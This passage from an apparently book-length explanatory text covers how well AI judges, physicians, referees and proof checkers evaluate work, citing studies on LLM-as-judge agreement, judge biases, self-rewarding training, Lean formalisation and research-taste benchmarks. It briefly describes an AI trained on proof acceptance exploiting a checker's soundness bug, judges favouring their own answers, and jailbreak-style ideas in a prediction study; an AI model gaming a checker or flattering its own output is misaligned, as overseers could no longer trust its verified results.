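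*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made the best-known early case for using models to judge chatbot answers. Six chatbots answered 80 questions and a follow-up to each. GPT-4 and 58 people, most of them graduate students, then compared the answers in pairs. On answers to the initial questions, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two people.

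These figures leave out ties. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and counted a tie if its verdict changed. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time on both the first answers and the follow-ups. This was about as often as people agreed with each other, which was 63% on the first answers and 67% on the follow-ups.

Many of the comparisons were also easy, because the chatbots ranged from GPT-4 to a model that hadn't been trained to chat. Agreement was about 70% when two chatbots were similarly good and nearly 100% when one was much better. A developer choosing between two versions of the same model can expect agreement closer to 70%.

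If each person independently sides with the majority view about 89% of the time, two people will agree about 81% of the time. A judge that always gave the majority view would agree with a person about 89% of the time, and one that gave it 94% of the time would agree with a person about 85% of the time, as GPT-4 did. On these assumptions, GPT-4 matched the majority view more often than a single person did.

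The overall figure also hid how poorly GPT-4 graded maths. On ten maths questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. In at least one case it could solve the problem by itself but was misled by the answers it read. When it solved each problem first and then graded the answers with its own solution in view, it failed in only 3 trials.

### Models that train on their own verdicts

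Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, argued that training a superhuman model will take superhuman feedback. A reward model trained on human preferences may be limited by human performance, and it usually stops learning once the main training begins. To get past the human level, they had one model both write answers and judge them, hoping it would improve at both.

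They started with Llama 2 70B and trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging whose scores agreed with people's rankings. Each round of self-training then had five steps:

1. A separate model writes new requests in the style of the human-written ones.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each request.
3. The same model scores every answer out of 5, three times, and the researchers average the scores.
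4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, unless their scores are equal.
5. Training makes the model more likely to give the better answer of each pair and less likely to give the worse one.

The improved model then writes and judges the answers for the next round.

| | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
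| After training on human examples | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one round of self-training | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

GPT-4 judged the answers to produce the win rates, and the answers more than doubled in length, so part of the gain may reflect a machine judge's bias toward long answers. But the researchers also compared answers to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and saw the same trend. Maths and logical reasoning improved little or not at all.

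The model's judging improved much less than its answers did. Training on human examples of judging had raised its agreement with people's rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-training added only 3 points. Because the rankings came from people, this test couldn't have shown that the model judged better than they did. Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off eventually.

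*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by a team from Meta and two universities, tries to keep the judge improving by adding a third role. The model writes answers, judges them, and then acts as a *meta-judge* that compares two of its own judgements of the same answer and picks the more accurate one. The team trained the judge on these choices, concentrating on answers to which the judge had given widely varying scores, because it was least certain about those.

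They started from a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, and ran four rounds. The win rates again came from GPT-4, this time corrected for length.

| Round | Win rate, self-rewarding only | Win rate, with meta-judge | Judge's agreement with people, with meta-judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% | 63.2% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 57.7% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 66.6% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 63.0% |

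The answers kept improving, according to GPT-4, but the judge's agreement with people peaked in round 2 and then fell back to its starting level. The test had only 190 requests, so some of this movement may be due to chance.

The meta-judge was also biased, and training made it more so. At first it preferred the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time, but after one round it did so 98% of the time. When two judgements gave the same score, it picked whichever came first 88% of the time, up from 48%. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 out of 5 to more than 4.7, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. The team stopped training the judge after round 2.

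*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) suggests why self-training works and where it should stop working. It analyses a simplified version in which the reward for an answer is the log of the probability that the model already gives it. Training then makes likely answers likelier, whether right or wrong, much as a low temperature did for the chess models. In this version, training improves the model's use of information it already has but provides no information about which answers are wrong.

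A real LLM judge may do better than this, because it reads the finished answer and can detect a mistake it made while writing. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), which builds on that possibility, reports that earlier self-rewarding methods do poorly on maths and proposes that the model judge each step of a solution separately.

### Position, length and self-preference

Machine judges have several known biases, and one of the easiest to measure comes from the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice to produce pairs of similar answers, then asked three models which was better. When the order was swapped, GPT-4 kept the same verdict 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and an early version of Claude only 24%. When their verdicts changed, all three models usually favoured whichever answer came first. The test was hard, since people might not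 have been able to tell which answer was better in some of the pairs either.

To test for a bias towards length, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and padded each with a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and Claude preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, but GPT-4 only 9%.

*Self-preference*, a judge's tendency to overrate its own output or output like it, is harder to establish. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude gave its own answers a win rate 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, so Zheng and colleagues couldn't tell whether the higher win rates reflected self-preference. A controlled test would require rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

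These biases persist. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) puts the effect of position at 5–15%, of length at 10–20% and of self-preference at 10–25%, though these figures are best treated as rules of thumb. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. In June 2026, physicians and three recent models compared the same medical answers. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially for accuracy and clinical usefulness, although the physicians rated them lowest.

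Developers can correct for position bias by asking the judge twice, with the answers in both orders, and accepting a verdict only if it stays the same. Meta-Rewarding dealt with length by choosing the shortest of the high-scoring answers as the winner of each pair and the longest of the low-scoring ones as the loser. Without this, the model's answers grew longer. The usual advice for self-preference is to use a judge from a different model family.

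A bias that people and machines share is harder to notice. In Feng and colleagues' study, physicians also tended to favour longer answers. On accuracy, every system won more comparisons than it lost when its answer was the longer one. The longer answers may have been better, since they can include more of what a physician needs. But if people and machines both simply like length, they will agree more often because of it.

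### Leads that vanish, and the choice of panel

A machine can seem to beat people only because researchers score it against pooled ratings, as the example of Ann and Ben showed. He and colleagues checked for this effect in three sets of human ratings of software work. In one, nine students had rated how readable 124 pieces of code were. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.23 among the students and 0.28 between the model Mistral Large and the students' median rating. But a student scored against the median of the other eight reached 0.40, so the model's apparent lead disappeared.

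Looking only at difficult items can also give a machine a false lead over human raters. When three people rated a set of code summaries, their alpha was close to zero on the summaries where all three disagreed about how well the content was covered. GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.41 to 0.45 with their median on those summaries, but the researchers had selected them because the raters disagreed, so the raters were bound to score badly. He et al. then put a human rater in the machine's place and selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed. That person showed a similar lead over the other two, and on the same summaries GPT-4 Turbo's lead was smaller.

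GPT-4 kept a small lead only on disputed messages explaining a change to a program, where it agreed with individual raters slightly more than they agreed with each other about how well the message gave the reason for the change. Across all items, raters agreed with each other more than GPT-4 agreed with them in each of the nine comparisons, though the difference for readability could be due to chance.

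He and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, which were not consistently better than the older judges. These models are far better programmers than GPT-4 was, so a lack of programming skill probably doesn't explain why the judges differ from the human raters here. The raters' particular tastes may explain the difference.

The result of such a test can also depend on which people take part. The two panels mentioned earlier, one of three experts and one of five crowd workers, gave almost uncorrelated ratings to the same summaries. Narayanan had a language model rate all 1,600 of them. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts', depending on which quality was being rated, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers'.

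A weak judge can't explain this gap, because the experts predicted the crowd workers' ratings no better than the model did. When Narayanan compared models of increasing size, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd stayed close to zero. The crowd workers weren't answering at random, since each one's ratings correlated about 0.62 with the average of the others'. Their ratings depended partly on the news article, but hardly at all on which system had written the summary.

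A developer comparing summarising systems would therefore learn nothing from this crowd. That doesn't prove the experts right. Unlike the crowd workers, they had seen one another's first-round scores before giving their final ones, so some of their agreement may come from copying.

Using several machine judges doesn't solve the problem if they favour the same kinds of answers. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with three human raters as judges of answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. It reports correlations between pairs of judges.

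| Quality rated | Two people | Two models | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural use of language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Invented content | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Meeting the task's requirements | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

On the first two qualities, the models agreed with each other as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% and 66% as much. Averaging the models' scores brought them closer to the models' consensus rating, but not to the human one. The models came much closer to people, at 88%, on meeting the task's requirements, which is the easiest of the three qualities to check. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained judges on human ratings of health answers, which made the judges use more of the scale but barely changed which answers they ranked higher.

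### How many human labels a machine can save

Even an inaccurate judge could be useful if a developer could measure its errors and correct for them. The correction matters most when the model under test is better than the judge. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes/no questions right and marks a model wrong whenever the two disagree. Models A and B both get those 80 right, but A gets 5 of the other 20 right and B gets 15. The judge scores A at 95 and B at 85, ranking the worse model higher, because B disagrees with it more often.

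The standard correction uses a small number of expert labels:

estimate = judge's pass rate on many answers + (experts' pass rate − judge's pass rate) on the checked answers.

If the judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers, but passes 76% of a sample that experts also checked and the experts pass only 70% of that sample, the judge's pass rate seems to be 6 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 74%. This estimate is right on average but uncertain, because the checked sample is small. The question is how much the judge's 10,000 verdicts reduce that uncertainty.

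Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that the answer depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. With the best possible correction, each expert label does the work of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, 100 expert labels are worth at most 133.

The main theorem shows that if a judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the answers of the model it judges, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the factor above is at most 2. A developer who would need 1,000 expert labels without a machine judge still needs at least 500 with such a judge, however many verdicts it supplies.

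A judge with 90% accuracy could save so little because that accuracy may not reflect any ability to tell good answers from bad ones. If a model's answers are right 90% of the time, a judge that approves everything is also right 90% of the time, but its verdicts contain no information. Accuracy alone shows this ability only when the judge is more accurate than the model.

Dorner and colleagues found that real savings were usually smaller than the theorem allows. On a large multiple-choice test and on Zheng and colleagues' chat questions, the savings factor stayed below 2 in nearly every case, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model it judged. The exception was when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model.

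The limit can be higher for tasks where judging is easier than doing, because the judge can then be more accurate than the model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 4. The theorem also applies to any cheap judge, so crowd workers who are less accurate than the model can't replace many expert labels either.

### Physicians and other specialists

OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, tests models on realistic medical conversations. Physicians wrote a list of criteria for each conversation, such as whether the answer tells the user to seek emergency care, and GPT-4.1 checks which criteria an answer meets. OpenAI also asked physicians to improve its models' answers. The physicians' versions scored higher than the originals from 2024 models, but no higher than those from April 2025 models.

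Within a year, physicians seem to have reached a limit on writing better answers, but a physician who can't improve an answer may still be able to tell that it is better than another one. The scores also came from a machine grader, so they may miss improvements that only a physician would value.

*MeditronFO* (2026) compares a newer grader, Gemma-4-31B, with physicians on 29,511 decisions about whether a HealthBench answer met a criterion. The grader agreed with individual physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with each other, with an average F1 of 0.698 versus 0.672. Changing the grader can still change the results substantially. Gemma-4-31B scored the same model 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's published figures did on the full test and 11.6 points higher on its hardest part, but 6.4 points lower on the criteria that several physicians had agreed on.

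Feng and colleagues gave physicians a broader task. They collected 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool, during one week in June 2026. OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 answered the questions, and 149 American physicians compared the answers in pairs without knowing which system had written them. Each physician received questions from their own specialty and judged the answers on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness.

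The physicians preferred OpenEvidence on all five. For accuracy, its wins exceeded its losses by 25 percentage points. Claude and Gemini were close to even, and GPT-5.5 lost more often than it won, by 21 points.

The three general models then judged the same pairs. They mostly agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but not on the order of the rest. Feng and colleagues measured agreement with *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Four systems make six pairs, so two rankings that agree on four pairs and disagree on two have a tau of 0.33. Averaged over the five qualities, the tau with the physicians was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. Pooling the three models gave −0.07, no better than random order. The models' verdicts were also more lopsided than the physicians'.

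A developer could use such judges to find a clear winner, but not to decide which of two similar models to release. With only four systems, though, changing the order of one or two pairs changes tau a lot.

It is also unclear how far the physicians' ranking should be treated as the standard. They typically spent about two minutes on each comparison, and two physicians who rated the same pair agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the qualities and 0.09 on ease of checking. In the main analysis, OpenEvidence had its largest lead on quality of sources, even though the physicians rated this without seeing any citations. This suggests that a general impression influenced their ratings. GPT-5.5's answers were shorter than their rivals' in 83% of comparisons, so the physicians may have disliked them partly for being short. Nobody checked the answers against patient outcomes.

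OpenEvidence also ran the survey, and only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation. Its lead was smaller but still held among physicians without an OpenEvidence account and on 187 questions from HealthBench. Feng and colleagues mention another study in which 12 physicians from a single institution, scoring each answer separately, preferred general models to specialised tools. The winner also changed with the panel and procedure in the summary comparisons.

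Experts don't fully agree even when they take more time. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business experts wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on, and graded the answers of six leading models. Grading one set of six answers took about five hours, but two experts' rankings of the same answers had a tau of only 0.34, meaning they put a given pair in the same order about two-thirds of the time. The tau rose to 0.43 when Arnal and colleagues instead ranked the answers by how many items each satisfied on a checklist written for the question.

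On 33 of the questions, the experts also graded an answer by the question's author without knowing who had written it. They ranked it above every model's answer 74% of the time. The test favoured the human authors, which may explain why this result seems to contradict HealthBench's. The human authors had also written the checklists, and had rewritten each question, about 30 times on average, until a language model could satisfy no more than 60% of the question's checklist.

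### Who decides what people prefer

All of these studies treat some group's opinion as correct, and people disagree about whether a machine could ever improve on it. One side says a machine can't improve on human judgement of what people prefer, because people define that themselves. If you prefer the shorter of two bedtime stories, it is the better one for you, and a machine that picks the longer one is wrong, however capable it is.

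This argument is convincing when people judge what they themselves would like, but labellers mostly judge for others. Someone who picks the better of two answers for an RLHF project is in effect predicting what millions of strangers would like, and can easily be mistaken. A machine may predict the majority's choice better than one labeller does, as GPT-4 perhaps did in 2023. The argument also doesn't cover matters of fact, because whether two drugs interact doesn't depend on what the physicians rating the answer think.

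The other side holds that people's quick ratings differ from their considered judgement, and that a machine might predict the considered judgement better than the quick ratings do. Somebody may enjoy an answer that praises his business plan, then wish a month later that it had mentioned the costs he had left out. Judged by his later opinion, his first rating was a mistake, and a judge that marked the answer down was right. On this view, people still define what is good, but they do so by what they conclude after thinking it over.

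Zheng and colleagues found some evidence that people's first choices aren't final. When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, they showed the person GPT-4's judgement. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. But the researchers didn't also show them an equally fluent argument for their original choice, so some people may have given in to a confident explanation rather than noticed something they had missed.

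The translators who revised their own error marks are better evidence, because they changed their minds without reading a machine's opinion. For English to German, their revised marks also agreed clearly more with other people's marks, which suggests that a second look brought them closer to a shared standard. But the business experts still disagreed on a third of the pairs after hours of work. Careful thought may remove oversights but leave real differences in taste.

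A direct test would collect quick ratings, then ask the same people to judge again with plenty of time, the relevant facts and the best arguments for each answer. A machine would have to predict these second verdicts better than the people's own first ratings did. The main difficulty is that the second verdicts might depend on which arguments people read, or in what order. There would be a stable judgement to predict only if groups that read different arguments, or read them in a different order, reached the same verdicts. Otherwise, the machine could only be predicting the effect of one set of arguments.

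## Checking proofs and judging research proposals

Referees decide whether a piece of research is sound, and sometimes whether it is worth doing. In mathematics, a computer can now check whether a proof is sound without relying on anyone's opinion. Research proposals have no such check, so the standard is often what other researchers prefer.

### Twelve referees, 99% certain

In 1611 Johannes Kepler suggested that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof, which he had completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. It consisted of about 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data.

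The journal *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a panel of twelve referees. After four years their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't vouch for all the computer calculations. The journal's editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy and would not be able to certify the proof in the future either. The *Annals* published it in 2005 anyway.

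Hales had by then begun a project to check the whole proof by computer. In 2014 he and 21 colleagues finished verifying a reorganised version with two proof checkers. The referees had been right to believe the result, but they couldn't finish the checking needed to justify complete confidence.

A *proof checker* is a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes this as checking a proof exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People could in theory do this by hand, but there are too many steps.

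A textbook can prove in one line that the sum of two even numbers is even: 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). For a proof checker to accept this, you first define an even number as one that equals 2k for some whole number k. You then state the theorem that if a and b are even, so is a + b. To prove it, you use the definition to write a as 2m and b as 2n, give m + n as the k for a + b, and cite the rule of arithmetic that makes 2m + 2n equal to 2(m + n). If you gave m × n instead, the checker would reject the proof.

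A fairly small program called the *kernel* does the final check. Other software can propose steps by any method, including asking a language model, because the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow. A reader who trusts the kernel therefore doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the proof.

Kernels can have faults too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, mentions a recent "soundness bug" (a fault that could let an invalid proof through) in the popular proof checker Lean. Training an AI system to get proofs accepted would reward it for exploiting such a fault, just as training it against any other judge would reward it for exploiting that judge's consistent errors.

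### Fifteen thousand pages in 24 days

Hales's project took more than ten years, mostly because people had to translate the proof into a language that the checkers could read. AI agents now do this much faster. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked version of what is probably the longest proof people have ever written.

The proof is about groups, which are collections of transformations such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into *simple groups*, somewhat as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of these building blocks, made up of several infinite families and 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. The hard part was proving that nothing is missing from the list. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), about 100 mathematicians did this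 in more than 500 articles totalling roughly 15,000 pages.

Over 24 days, dozens of AI agents directed by Axiom's staff wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and conditions the author forgot to state, but 34 were serious enough for Axiom to call them noteworthy.

The most substantial problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, avoided the problem by taking a different route.

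Thirty-four noteworthy problems in 15,000 pages is about one every 440 pages. People tend to miss faults this rare, as the experiments with baggage and mammograms showed, and probably no one person has read all the articles closely. Specialists may already have known about some of the problems. Even so, the checker verified every step, which decades of refereeing had not done. People were again right about the theorem as a whole.

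### What the checker leaves to people

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't tell whether that statement means what its author intended. Xena illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

This looks right, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement. People would discover this particular mistake because they couldn't prove the statement.

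A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If someone accidentally limited the theorem to exponents divisible by 4, Lean would accept a fairly short proof that Fermat knew. The file could still be called "Fermat's Last Theorem", and every step in it would be valid.

Checking the statement can also be a lot of work. In the classification, the definitions that give the statement its meaning take up about 5,600 lines. That is far fewer than 43.1 million, but as of November 2026 Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. The author considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

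A valid proof is good evidence against some mistakes in the definitions. If the Monster, the largest sporadic group, were defined wrongly, the real Monster would probably be missing from the theorem's list of simple groups, so the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist. But a proof doesn't protect against mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove. For example, if the definition of "simple" left out some of the simple groups, there would be fewer groups to account for.

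Sometimes the formal statement isn't meant to be the paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open problem since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that its main theorem has been formally checked.

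Repeating a check can also require an unusually powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at the company's 13 million lines of Lean on Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. The check finished only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

These tasks are still much easier than refereeing 15,000 pages, because people only have to read the statement and its definitions while the machine checks the proof. Checking a proof with a kernel doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving.

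### How often referees disagree

The best evidence on how referees judge research that can't be checked mechanically comes from NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. In 2014 its organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%.

The committees rejected most papers, so they would often have agreed by chance. Two committees that each accepted 23% of papers at random would disagree on about 35% of them. Corrected for chance, the committees' agreement was low, with a kappa of only about 0.27. Each committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted.

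The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23%. The organisers estimated that about half of the accepted papers would have been different if they had run the whole process again.

Cortes and Lawrence later checked how often the papers from 2014 had been cited. Reviewers' scores had no correlation with citations among the accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among the rejected papers, most of which appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

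Citations are a doubtful measure of research quality, since a paper can attract them by being fashionable or by providing a useful dataset. *TastyBench*, an early test of "research taste" in language models, asked models to predict which papers would gain citations faster. The models did badly, but the researchers suspect that citations are a flawed measure.

NeurIPS reviewers also have an advantage over referees of proposals because they can read the results in the finished paper, while the referees have to guess what the results will be and whether they will matter.

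### Which proposal would an expert prefer?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests how well language models judge proposals for AI safety research by measuring their agreement with experienced researchers. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals, each labelled to show which proposal is better.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals. They started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for a training programme at Anthropic. Claude worked out what questions might have motivated these, then wrote new proposals to answer the questions. One question was how to anticipate attacks that a safety test hadn't been designed to catch. After several rounds of filtering, 135 new proposals for 45 questions remained.

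Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. Four researchers judged each proposal. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues could then compare each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion.

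| Preferences compared, between proposals for the same question | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| Before discussion, any confidence | 53% |
| After discussion, any confidence | 49% |
| After discussion, strong confidence | 68% |
| After discussion, strong confidence, scores at least 2 points apart | 83% |

Agreement by chance would be about 50%, so the researchers' first impressions were close to useless for predicting their colleagues' views. Discussion alone didn't help. Agreement was clearly better than chance only for preferences that people felt sure of after discussion, and the 83% figure comes from fewer than 20 pairs.

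The recorded discussions explain some of the disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time could fix these mistakes. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would work on other models, and 21% from different views on how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. Nobody knows yet which expectations are right, and there may be no right way to weigh the three criteria.

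For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the label. Most pairs compared proposals for different questions. Researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the labeller agreed with the labels an estimated 77% of the time.

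Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. With 92 pairs, a random guesser would usually score between 40% and 60%, and the best of 19 could be expected to get close to 60%, so Fable's score on its own is weak evidence of any skill. Fable also improved with effort, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest, which is a little more evidence. It improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

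Newer models did no better in a rerun that Sarah Wang reported in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*). Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Astra is one of the strongest public models, so general ability doesn't seem to carry over to this task.

### What a score below chance could mean

Noise in the labels can't explain scores this low. If researchers agree 77% of the time and their errors are independent, as Ann's and Ben's were, each is right about 87% of the time. A flawless judge would then match the labels about 87% of the time.

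The simplest explanation for a score slightly below 50% is bad luck. Some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs, so misjudging one proposal can lower a model's score by several points. Testing the model on a second set of pairs would show whether the low score was bad luck.

If it wasn't, the model can tell the proposals apart but tends to pick the ones experts like less, much as some of the Czech readers had the labels backwards. Reversing such a judge's answers would make them more accurate than chance.

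Baig and colleagues found that models focused on how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to, and that this made their judgements worse. When the researchers removed the question, the models' scores on 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Models also changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when the order of the proposals was reversed.

The way the proposals were produced may have made the test harder for models too. Opus 4.6 had already filtered out many of the proposals it judged weak, so the remaining proposals may differ mainly in ways that models don't detect.

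The last possibility is that the model is right and the researchers share a bias. Agreement with experts can't rule this out, as the physicians' comparisons of medical answers showed. It seems less likely here than a failure by the models, but ten researchers from two organisations could well have similar tastes. The researchers also had little time to think. A commenter on *TASTE* at the forum LessWrong calculated that they had about ten minutes to read and discuss each proposal, and thought that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

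Showing the models examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. Baig and colleagues read the models' explanations and found that models often used the examples to work out which techniques particular researchers liked. A model that learned this well might score highly without becoming better at judging research.

### Predicting the results of experiments

A better test would be to carry out the proposals and see what happens. This is expensive, but researchers can get much the same effect by asking judges to predict the results of completed studies, then checking the predictions against what the studies found.

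In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues tested whether language models and 171 neuroscience experts could tell summaries of recent neuroscience papers from copies with altered results. For example, an altered summary might report that activity in a brain region fell when it had risen. The models picked the original 81% of the time on average, and the experts 63%. Even the experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable about the topic reached only 66%.

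The models, all old ones by now, didn't explain their choices. The researchers measured which version was more predictable to each model. The models may therefore have favoured the original because the edited summary read slightly less naturally, which language models are good at detecting. Luo and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the papers and found no sign of it. The study is still strong evidence that models can pick up patterns in a scientific literature that experts miss, because the experts saw the same two versions.

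In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen, Chenglei Si and colleagues set a task closer to judging proposals. They showed judges two ideas for solving the same problem, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety training, and asked which had performed better in published tests. In language processing, 25 experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance, while a version of GPT-4.1 trained on about 6,000 earlier pairs and combined with a system that looked up papers was right 64.4% of the time. On the full set of 1,585 pairs from all fields, the trained version reached 77%.

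Without this training, the leading models of the time did no better than chance, even when they could consult the same papers. The model evidently needed thousands of correct answers to learn from as well as the literature, like the personality model that improved so much after training on questionnaire scores. AI researchers seldom get that kind of practice, because they only learn how their own few ideas turned out and rarely see a fair comparison with the ideas they rejected.

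Ideas that fail tend not to be published, so published papers are an unusual sample. The trained model's 63.6% accuracy on unpublished ideas is a more realistic guide to its usefulness. The model also had the advantage of training on examples of the outcome it had to predict, as did the computer that was compared with Facebook friends. That doesn't matter to a developer who only wants good predictions, but it means the result doesn't show how well experts could do with the same practice.

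Models do much worse when they have to predict whether a result will appear at all. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 17,429 questions from 4,760 scientific advances in eight fields and tested six models, the newest of which was GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 was right 79.2% of the time when choosing which of four approaches would lead to an advance, compared with 25% for guessing. It scored 49.1% on whether an advance would happen by a given date, below the 57% it would have scored by always answering "no".

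One question was whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain type of drug strengthens morphine's pain relief in mice without worsening its effects on breathing. GPT-5.4 answered no because so narrow a finding was unlikely to appear by then, but it did appear. That reasoning would be sensible for a narrow claim picked at random, but Wu and colleagues based their questions on published findings or altered versions of them. This unusual mix may partly explain the low scores. However, the models also predicted that advances would come later than they did, by 9.5 months on average for GPT-5.4.

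When the models had to propose their own method, their suggestions were fairly plausible but rarely resembled what scientists had done. Even the highest-scoring of the six, GPT-5.4, got only 3.3 out of 10 for resemblance. A low score doesn't prove that the model's method would have failed, since nobody tried it. Wu and colleagues' main results include no human forecasters, so they can't show whether people would have done better.

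The strongest recent result for machines comes from a test that let them learn from experiments as they went. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model decided which experiments to run, a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results, and the model planned the next round. At least two human experts worked on each problem, and the best human attempt served as the baseline.

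Claude Opus 5.5 beat this baseline. It matched the best expert's score with about 2.3 times less computing, at around a thirtieth of the average cost of a human run. The 2.3 figure is uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. Like *TASTE*, the test measures a kind of research taste, but here a model that guesses badly gets a disappointing result and can change course. That may be why models do well on this test and so poorly at comparing proposals on paper.

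### Correlated errors in safety research

Feedback from experiments is much harder to get when the question is whether an advanced AI system is safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss a plan to have AI agents do an increasing share of *alignment* research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. Each generation of agents would produce the evidence that the next is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this evidence could be convincing but badly wrong, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

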